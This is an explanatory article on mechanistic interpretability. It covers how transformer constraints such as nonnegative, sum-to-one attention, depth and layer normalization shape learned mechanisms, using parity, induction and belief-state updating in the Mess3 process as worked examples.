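# How architectural constraints shape the mechanisms transformers learn

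## How a transformer computes and where it is constrained

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually of text, and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. Before training, designers fix the architecture, including the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the operations that connect them. Training then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside those operations, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to turn input into output. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have to work it out from the network itself.

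A transformer's architecture limits which mechanisms it can learn. An architectural constraint is a limit on what a network can compute, whatever its weights. If a task requires an operation that one part of the network cannot perform, the network must learn to work around the limit using other parts, or it will do the task badly. Following a text through the network shows where these limits come from.

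### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Models differ in where they cut the text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). A lookup table then turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the original design represents word order.

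The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative. The width of the network is the number of dimensions in this vector, which was 512 in the original transformer and is tens of thousands in some large models.

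Each layer has two components. The attention component consists of several heads working side by side, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. In a language model a causal mask restricts that movement, so that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. In the original version it computes

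$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

which expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 (the "neurons"), sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. The zeroing makes the operation nonlinear, so a feed-forward layer can bend and fold what the heads deliver.

Layer normalization keeps a vector's coordinates in a workable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Vaswani and colleagues normalized the stream after each addition. Many later models instead normalize only the copy of the stream that a component reads.

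After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, so the network predicts the next token after each token of its input. To generate longer text, it appends one token to the input and runs again.

### Inside an attention head

Write $x_s$ for the residual stream at position $s$. A head multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query $q_s = W_Q x_s$ and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$. For a destination position $d$, it compares the query there with the key at each source position $s$ up to $d$, and softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights:

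$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_d \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{s' \le d} e^{\,q_d \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the head size, the number of dimensions of the query and the key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ stops the scores from growing with head size. Every weight is positive because exponentials are always positive, and the weights for one destination sum to one because the denominator is the sum of the numerators.

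What the head adds to the stream at $d$ is a weighted sum, here in the notation of Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*:

$$c_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s, \qquad v_s = W_O W_V x_s$$

The value vector $v_s$ includes the output matrix $W_O$. Vaswani and colleagues instead stacked the results of all heads and multiplied the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two forms are equivalent, because the large matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, so that each head makes its own independent addition to the stream.

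Their rewriting also splits the head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, made of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what it copies from there. If the attention weights from a run are held fixed, the rest of the head is a linear function of the residual stream.

That split causes errors that Elhage and colleagues observed in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit compares the current word ("in" or "at") with "keep", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" together. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". That head can't avoid this with any choice of weights, though other parts of a larger network may mask it.

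### One head on three tokens

Our example is a head of size 4 at the third position of a three-token text, with two-dimensional value vectors so that we can draw them.

| Position | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 3) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

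The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 3) + 0.090 × (2, 2), or about (2.18, 0.91). If we plot the three value vectors, they form the corners of a triangle, and the output is a point inside it, close to the side that joins the first two. Different queries and keys could move the output only within this triangle.

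A weighted average of this kind, with no negative weights and a total of one, is a convex combination, and the region it can reach is the convex hull of the vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that the right attention weights can reach every point of the hull. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so with several distinct corners a head can only approach them.)

Now suppose the task needs the difference between the first two value vectors, (3, 0) − (0, 3) = (3, −3). The head cannot produce it, because none of the three value vectors has a negative coordinate and an average of nonnegative numbers is never negative. For the same reason, it cannot produce the difference between any other two of them. Subtracting the second vector from the first would take weights of 1, −1 and 0, which break both rules because one weight is negative and the total is 0 rather than 1.

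A combination can also break only one of the rules. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) give the combination 1.5*u* − 0.5*v*, whose weights sum to one but include a negative weight. With the first two value vectors, it equals (4.5, −1.5), which lies past the first corner of the triangle. The plain sum of the same two vectors, (3, 3), has no negative weights, but its weights total two, and it also falls outside the triangle.

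*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) points out that a head's output is never longer than its longest value vector, and that no convex combination can compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), although several heads and layers together can. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) adds that a head cannot easily output zero. It can do so only if the value vectors it attends to are zero or cancel out. In the example it cannot, because the zero vector lies outside the triangle.

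All of this applies only to one head with given value vectors, and *Settling* (2026) warns against extending it to whole transformers. The OV circuit can give value vectors any sign. The first head could attend to position 1 and write (3, 0) while a second attends to position 2 and writes (0, −3). Their sum in the residual stream would be (3, −3), the difference that neither head can compute from the original value vectors.

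Skianis and colleagues therefore call nonnegativity a weak constraint in a standard transformer. They compared an ordinary transformer of about 70 million parameters with one whose attention weights could be negative. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.09 for the first and 21.00 for the second, with one training run each. The constraint mattered more in a Backpack, an architecture that predicts from a fixed set of vectors for each word and has nothing downstream that can flip a sign. Allowing negative weights where those vectors combine cut perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. But perplexity measures how well a network predicts and gives little information about how it does so. A network might work around the constraint with almost no loss of accuracy and still have quite different internal mechanisms as a result.

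### The constraints

Six limits matter for what follows.

- A layer computes all positions at the same time. A recurrent network, the older design, builds each internal state from the one before, so a text of *n* tokens takes *n* steps. A self-attention layer needs a constant number of steps however long the text is. The price is that a head at position 10 has access to position 9 only as the previous layer left it, without anything the current layer is computing there. (Writing text token by token brings some sequence back, since each new token starts a new run.)
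- Attention weights are never negative, so one head cannot subtract one position's value vector from another's.
- Attention weights sum to one. A head has to hand out its whole share even when no position holds anything useful, and trained heads often put the surplus on a fixed token, an attention sink.
- Layer normalization discards overall size. Multiply every coordinate of a vector by ten and the normalized version is practically the same. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because most of it can fold into the neighboring weights, but the rescaling factor differs from input to input and cannot.
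- Heads are few and small. The original transformer divides its 512 dimensions among 8 heads of size 64, and sizes of 64 or 128 remain common. A head has a single set of attention weights for each destination, and a head of size 64 can carry at most 64 independent numbers from one position to another.
- The residual stream has a fixed width, and all communication between layers goes through it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, by Elhage and colleagues' count, there are 100 times as many neurons upstream as there are dimensions to carry their results. They infer that layers must share the space by superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions.

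Scaling up can relax only some of these limits. With more computing power, designers can add attention heads or widen the residual stream, and those limits may stop constraining the model at some size. Softmax weights cannot be negative at any scale, so allowing negative weights would require a different operation.

### What counts as a mechanism, and how to find one

A mechanism is the series of steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output, described in terms of the network's parts. Good performance on a task does not reveal the mechanism behind it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network used a form of Fourier transform, which researchers understood only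 in retrospect.

The induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, is an example of a fully described mechanism. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Potter" and now reads "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer has copied to each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "Potter" contains information about "Mrs". In the second layer, the query at the new "Mrs" matches that information, the head attends to "Potter", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token. The researchers tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help with prediction, and the heads still attended to the right places. Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, an architectural limit that arises because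 one head has to finish before the other can use its result.

Researchers find mechanisms partly by looking at activations, the vectors a network computes as it runs. These vectors have too many dimensions to picture, so researchers often use principal component analysis to project them onto the few directions along which they vary most. When Piotrowski and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, the attention head's value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token in the vocabulary, at the corners of a triangle.

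The logit lens, another kind of projection, applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer, as if the network had to make its prediction there. The top-ranked token at layer 10 may drop in rank at later layers, and those layers may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

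Researchers can study a model's weights without running it on any particular input. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the QK and OV matrices of a one-layer model without feed-forward layers to list which combinations of earlier and current tokens raise the probability of each next token. The lists are enormous (a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives an OV table of 2.5 billion entries), and the same multiplication doesn't work through feed-forward layers because they are nonlinear.

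Testing whether a part of the network matters requires interfering with it. Ablation deletes a part's output, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In the standard case, which Lincroft and colleagues describe, researchers run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activation at one layer and position, and substitute it for the original activation when they run the network on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. Path patching changes only what one chosen part passes to another.

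Interventions also have limitations. Ablation can push a network into states that did not occur in training, where its behavior may reveal little about how it normally works. Patching identifies the parts that cause the difference between two prompts but, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, misses whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the outcome depends on the choice of prompts and measure, so a successful patch is evidence that a part contributes under one setup, but not a complete account of the algorithm.

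Researchers also haven't settled which parts of a transformer a description should name. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that one representation may be spread over several heads or even layers. A head is therefore a natural unit of the architecture but not necessarily of the mechanism. This is much less of a problem in a network with one layer and two heads, where a researcher can inspect every head and compare it with a calculation done by hand.

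## What it means for an architecture to dictate a mechanism

A researcher who finds the same mechanism in several trained transformers may conclude that the architecture dictates it. "Dictate" can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that an architecture dictates a mechanism can mean that no weights solve the task any other way, or that no weights solve it at all. Only a proof can establish that no weights solve a task, because a failed training run may just mean that training went badly. A single set of weights that solves the task refutes the claim, even if someone wrote them by hand. The proof holds only for the exact architecture it defines.

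An architecture may also allow many solutions but require all the accurate ones to share a feature. Ran-Milo (2026) proves this for attention sinks on one task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Such a proof has to assume low error and show that the feature follows. Finding the feature in a hundred trained networks is weaker evidence, because the feature might come from their similar training rather than the architecture.

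One solution may also need fewer resources than another. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) studies a counting task in which one strategy needs a single hidden neuron and another needs a neuron for every token in the alphabet. To support a claim about such a difference, researchers need a working example of each solution, with its size in parameters, layers or bits of precision. Ideally, they also prove that the larger solution can't be made smaller. A difference in size is a reasonable guide to what a small network will do, but a large network may have room for either solution.

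Finally, training may consistently produce one solution even though others exist. To show this, researchers need to identify an alternative that works in theory, then check that many training runs from different random starting weights don't reach it. The cause could still be the data or the training method, so they should also train a different architecture in the same way before attributing the result to the architecture.

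### Parity and the influence of one token

The parity task illustrates the difference between these claims well. Given a string of zeros and ones, the network must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer. A recurrent network can solve the task with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one. A transformer must combine all the positions in a fixed number of layers.

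*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a simplified transformer with "hard" attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, cannot compute parity. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can make every head attend to those bits, so the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any of the others changes the parity but not the output.

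For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one token changes the output at the last position by at most a constant divided by *n*, the length of the input. If a head's scores can differ by at most 5, the highest-scoring token gets at most e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other. Because the weights sum to one, that token gets at most 1.5 percent of the attention in a 10,000-token text, and doubling the text roughly halves this maximum. Further layers don't remove the problem, because the changed token's position again gets only a small share of the attention and all the other positions have changed only slightly.

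Hahn concluded that on long strings the network's cross-entropy approaches the level of guessing. Cross-entropy is a measure of error that penalizes unconfident answers as well as wrong ones, so this result doesn't limit accuracy. For example, a network is always right if it gives "odd" a probability of 50.001 percent when the number of ones is odd and 49.999 percent when it is even.

### A transformer that computes parity

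Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built such a network by hand. It has two layers with two heads each, and its input is the string preceded by a marker token at position 0. For example, the string 10110 has three ones and, with the marker, six tokens.

1. In the first layer, one head attends equally to all six positions. A head can only average, so it cannot deliver the count itself, but it writes 3/6 into the residual stream at every position.
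2. The feed-forward layer compares this fraction with the position's own number divided by six, which the position vector supplies. The two agree only at position 3, where the layer writes a mark of size 1/6.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and adds what it finds of the mark. Another attends more to even positions and subtracts what it finds. The mark is at an odd position, so the total is positive and the network answers "odd".

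The subtraction relies on the two heads having OV circuits of opposite sign. When the number of tokens is even, the final score has size

$$\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where *c* sets how strongly each head favors its positions and *n* includes the marker. With *c* = 1 our example gets a score of 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 51 percent for "odd". At 1,000 tokens the probability of the right answer is about 50.00004 percent. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no errors.

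Layer normalization can restore the lost confidence because it rescales even a tiny vector to a standard size. Chiang and Cholak proved that layer normalization can bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero if it divides by the exact standard deviation. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the cross-entropy again climbs toward the level of guessing as strings get longer.

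Their construction also needs position vectors that contain the position divided by the input length, so the vectors change with the length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence but needed a third layer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, then gave a four-layer version that also works with a causal mask. Neither uses layer normalization. Hahn's bound does not apply to them because their position vectors grow along the text, and the attention scores grow with them, so a head can put nearly all its attention on one token among thousands.

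A one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved this using average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length *n*. For parity, it equals *n*. In a one-layer transformer, each number a head outputs is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The network then effectively uses these ratios to check the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree doesn't grow with the input length. A known theorem limits the average sensitivity of such a procedure to about √*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 bits, that limit is on the order of 100, while parity has an average sensitivity of 10,000.

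### Why training rarely finds it

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors as their construction, but none learned parity under any settings they tried. To see why, they varied the weight that scales the count of ones in the working network, where its correct value is 1. If the weight is 1.01, a string with 100 ones produces a count of 101 and the wrong answer, but increasing the weight slightly more makes the answer right again. Gradient descent adjusts weights in whichever direction reduces the error locally, and when the error oscillates this fast, that direction gives almost no information about where the solution is. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea beyond parity, linking functions that depend jointly on more bits to more sharply curved error surfaces.

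Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this is not a quirk of one hand-built network. To be highly sensitive on long strings, a transformer needs either large weights or strong magnification from layer normalization, which happens when the standard deviation it divides by is close to zero. A small random change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, so the magnification drops sharply and most of the sensitivity is lost.

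Their theorem measures the damage from changing the weights as the average squared change in the output, with answers coded as +1 and −1. On this scale, replacing every answer with zero causes damage of 1. For a wide network that computes parity, even an arbitrarily small random change to the weights causes about that much damage or more once strings are long enough. The solution is therefore a very sharp minimum, a point where the error is low but rises steeply in almost every direction.

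Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length and task. For parity, the minima became steadily sharper as strings got longer. For majority (whether more than half the bits are ones) and for reporting the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. They measured only runs that had learned the task, including 39 for parity at length 25. So transformers can learn parity at a short fixed length, but the solution gets harder to find as the length increases.

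Parity is hard for a transformer to compute in one pass, but allowing intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit.

Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem covers only very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask, and that it describes the error surface but not the path training takes across it. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that the weights that compute parity with a fixed margin of confidence at all large input lengths have zero volume in weight space, so random starting weights will almost surely miss them. They call such functions unlearnable.

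That conclusion seems too strong as an account of training, because the same theorem covers the first-bit task, which Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Zero volume cannot by itself explain why parity is so much harder. It does fit what happens on longer strings. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of 10-bit strings and then tested them on 1,000 bits, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. (Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length fixed this.)

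*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites recent proofs that full parity is hard for gradient descent more generally, so the transformer architecture can't be the only reason transformers struggle to learn it. But in earlier experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, recurrent networks fit parity easily and generalized to longer strings, which is good evidence that the architecture contributes.

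### When one layer is too few

Depth also matters for the induction task, in which the network must predict the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, after reading "Mrs Potter", it should predict "Potter" when it next sees "Mrs".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do this for inputs of length *n* only if

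$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\ge\; C n$$

for some positive constant *C*, where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the embedding dimension and *p* the number of bits of precision. Two layers can manage with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n* (if the alphabet has no more than *n* symbols). Doubling the text therefore doubles the size that one layer needs, whereas two layers need only a fixed number of extra bits.

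The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice may send Bob a single message but doesn't know which bit he wants, so the message must contain at least *k* bits of information. The transformer's input is a sequence in which Bob chooses the symbol before each of Alice's bits, using a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for the rest. The sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction output is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

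To compute that output, Bob needs only two things from Alice for each head: the weighted average of the value vectors at Alice's positions, and the total weight behind that average. Sending both for every head takes a number of bits proportional to *hmp*. If *hmp* were much smaller than *k*, Alice would have encoded *k* arbitrary bits in a shorter message, which is impossible. Since the sequence has 2*k* + 1 tokens, *hmp* must grow in proportion to its length. A larger feed-forward layer after the head would not help, because the proof already allows any function there.

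A head in a one-layer transformer computes each key from one token and its position, so it cannot search for "the token after a question mark". An induction head can do this kind of search only because a head in the layer below has already passed along which token came before. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), similar arguments show that a small one-layer transformer cannot check whether nested brackets match.

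The bound means that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot perform induction on long enough texts. If the network can grow, the bound only sets a minimum size for a given text length, and at ordinary lengths it may not exclude much. The original transformer's 8 heads and 512 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, give a product of 65,536, so the theorem leaves open whether one layer of that size could handle a few thousand tokens. The evidence at that scale comes from training experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found one-layer transformers difficult to train on induction but succeeded with two layers. The bound also doesn't prove that a two-layer network must use an induction head. Proving that would require showing that every good two-layer solution contains one.

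### Algorithm and implementation

A mechanism has both an algorithm and an implementation. The algorithm is the series of steps, such as "find the earlier occurrence, then copy what followed". The implementation is how those steps are laid out across heads, neurons and directions in the residual stream. An architectural constraint may fix the algorithm without fixing the implementation.

Two of the parity networks, Chiang and Cholak's and the three-layer one by Kozachinskiy and Steifer, share an algorithm. They count the ones, find the position whose number equals the count, and check whether that position is odd or even. Chiang and Cholak's network uses a feed-forward layer to mark the position and two opposed heads to read the mark, while Kozachinskiy and Steifer's uses a single head that attends almost entirely to that position. Comparing the two networks head by head would therefore show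 little in common.

*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) trained transformers on a task that requires working out from the context which of five possible distances to look back. Two-layer transformers failed with every combination of heads tested. Three-layer transformers succeeded, and their attention patterns matched a solution worked out in advance. The first layer extracted the probabilities of moving from one token to another, the second combined them, and the third selected the distance. When the second layer had only one, two or three heads instead of five, the network divided up the work differently but kept the same algorithm, with the layers performing these operations in the same order.

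Researchers can disagree about whether two networks run the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how much detail they include when describing it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on modular addition learned either a "Clock" algorithm, which adds angles on a circle, or a "Pizza" algorithm, which works from the average of two points on the circle, depending on small changes to the training setup. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts these as different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reexamines the networks and argues that they share one geometry under certain conditions on their embeddings.

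*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes some of the confusion to the word "universality", which can refer to shared features, shared circuits or a shared algorithm. Networks can share one of these without sharing all of them. One set of experiments on a related task, composing the elements of a mathematical group, found the same algorithm in every network, but with representations that varied from one random start to the next. Later work on permutation groups found circuits built on a different principle, so even the claim of a shared algorithm is disputed.

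## Parallel attention and step-by-step inference

Researchers can more easily see how an architecture shapes the algorithm a model learns when they already know the best possible algorithm, as they do for sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. The best predictor of such a sequence reads one token at a time and updates its estimate of the hidden state at every step. An attention layer cannot do this, because it computes all positions at once. Experiments on small transformers show what training produces instead.

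### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few internal states. At each step it moves to another state or stays where it is, and it emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens.

The Mess3 process, which Marzen and Crutchfield studied in 2017, has three states (A, B and C) and three tokens (0, 1 and 2). At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and stays in the same state with probability 1 − 2*x*. It then emits the token that matches its current state (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. If *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the state stays the same in 70 percent of steps, and 60 percent of the tokens match the state.

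To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer needs only a belief state: a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Before the first token, the belief is the stationary distribution π, the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run. For Mess3 that is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After each token *z*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief η into a new one:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

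Here η is a row of three probabilities, and $T^{(z)}$ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting *z*. The denominator is the sum of the three numbers in the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

Suppose *x* = 0.15, α = 0.6 and the first token is 0. The belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may then move, so the belief becomes more even, at (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the second token is also 0, the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, rescales them, and gets (0.735, 0.133, 0.133).

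How far a token shifts the belief depends on the tokens before it. A worked introduction to Mess3, *towards understanding the representation of belief state*, gives examples with α = 0.85 and *x* = 0.05. At the start of a text, the token 1 raises the probability of B from 0.33 to 0.85. After three 2s in a row, the same token raises it only to 0.40. Exact inference therefore can't assign each token a fixed effect and add the effects up.

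### Belief states in the residual stream

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible texts form the process's belief-state geometry. For Mess3, this geometry is a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of width 64 on Mess3 and looked for this shape. They used linear regression to find a plane in the final residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern sharpened gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression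 wasn't simply reproducing whatever targets it was fitted to.

This test is weaker for Mess3 than it looks. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state* shows that a fixed matrix can convert the next-token probabilities back into the belief unless α or *x* is exactly one third. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore contain something equivalent to the belief in its last layer, regardless of how the network computes it.

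The other main process that Shai and colleagues study, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then their "exclusive or", and starts again. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle a text begins can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues couldn't find the full geometry of these beliefs in any single layer, but they found it in the combined activations of all layers. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). They also cite a transformer built by hand to solve RRXOR, in which the beliefs have no such linear layout. This shows that the architecture doesn't require the layout, though training seems to favor it.

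Later work cast doubt on the regression. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) shifted the activations of Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network along the directions that an ordinary regression picks out, and the predictions barely changed. The regression had put more than 90 percent of its squared weight on one direction in which the activations hardly vary. When they penalized large weights, the regression found a different plane, and shifts in that plane changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires. The fractal in that plane is visibly distorted. So the network uses something like a belief state, but a less exact one than the original pictures suggested.

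None of this explains how a transformer computes a belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether their networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. Piotrowski and colleagues studied that question in a network small enough to examine completely.

### What one attention layer can add up

In a first layer, the value vector at each position depends only on the token there and the position's number. The contribution from position 3 therefore cannot take account of the tokens at positions 1 and 2, though exact inference requires this. Simplex (2025), a research organization that several of these researchers belong to, explains the resulting problem in its July progress report. An observer must decide what to believe about the hidden state when it may only add up contributions that each come from looking back at one position.

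Piotrowski and colleagues' answer starts from the stationary belief. For each token so far, it takes the belief that this token alone would justify about the present state, and adds the difference from π:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \Big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \pi\Big]$$

$S_d$ is the hidden state at position *d*, and $z_s$ is the token at position *s*. They call this formula the constrained belief update. It is an informed guess about what attention computes, and they don't prove that it is the best a single layer can do. For instance, the QK circuit could make the attention weights depend on the tokens, but the formula doesn't use this ability.

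Older tokens count for less because the process may have moved since. In Mess3 (for *x* up to one third) a step is equivalent to the following lottery. With probability 3*x* the process draws a new state at random from all three, and otherwise it stays where it is. Each state has a probability *x* of coming up in the draw, so the total probability of staying put is (1 − 3*x*) + *x*, or 1 − 2*x*, as it should be. A fresh draw makes all earlier evidence worthless, so each step shrinks the belief's distance from π by the same factor:

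$$\eta T - \pi = (1-3x)(\eta - \pi)$$

where *T* is the sum of the three matrices $T^{(z)}$. For *x* = 0.15 the factor is 0.55. A token's correction has 0.55 of its original size after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. If $g_z$ is the correction from a token *z* at the current position, the whole formula becomes

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} (1-3x)^{\,d-s}\, g_{z_s}$$

With α = 0.6, the correction for a 0 is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) − π, or about (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). (The row-by-row normalization of the matrices in the paper's main text rescales every correction for Mess3 by the same amount.) The factor 1 − 3*x* is an eigenvalue of *T*, and in the general version of the theory, such eigenvalues give the decay of attention. When *x* is above 1/3, the factor is negative, which a single head can't reproduce.

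For a text of only 0s, again with *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the constrained sum compares with exact inference as follows.

| Text so far | Exact probability of state A | Constrained sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 00 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 000 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum counts repeated evidence too generously, because a fourth 0 adds as much as the first one did. When α is near one third, all three tokens are about equally likely in every state, each correction is tiny, and the two columns would almost agree. With α = 0.85, two 0s already bring the sum to 1.13, which isn't a probability at all. (A residual stream can hold such a number without difficulty.)

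The formula also explains why attention should produce a fractal. Each new token multiplies the existing deviation from π by 0.55 and adds one of three fixed corrections. The set of reachable points is therefore made of three copies of itself, each scaled by 0.55 and shifted toward a different corner. At *x* = 1/6, where the factor is one half, the result would be the Sierpinski triangle. This rule can run step by step, but unlike Bayes' rule it also expands into a plain sum, which attention can compute in parallel.

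### Making the weights sum to one

The corrections require a weight of 1 on the current token, 0.55 on the one before it, 0.30 on the one before that, and so on. These weights sum to 1 at the first position, 1.55 at the second and 1.85 at the third. Attention weights must sum to 1 at every position, so a head can't use these values directly.

Earlier tokens can reach the current position only through attention. If the head implements the constrained update, the weight times the value vector must equal the correction for each of them. The value vector at position *s* is the same whichever later position reads it, so all of the shrinkage has to come from the attention weight:

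$$A_{d+1,s} = (1-3x)\,A_{d,s} \qquad \text{for } d > s$$

The value vector's length then compensates for the overall level of those weights. Write *f* for the linear map that takes the residual stream to the plane of the triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues derive

$$f(v_s) = \frac{1-3x}{A_{s+1,s}}\; g_{z_s}$$

so a position that gets little attention from its successor needs a long value vector.

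The current token has a second route, because its embedding is already in the stream before attention adds anything. Only the total of the two routes has to be right:

$$f(x_d) + A_{d,d}\, f(v_d) = g_{z_d}$$

Self-attention can therefore take whatever share the earlier tokens leave over, and the embedding makes up the difference.

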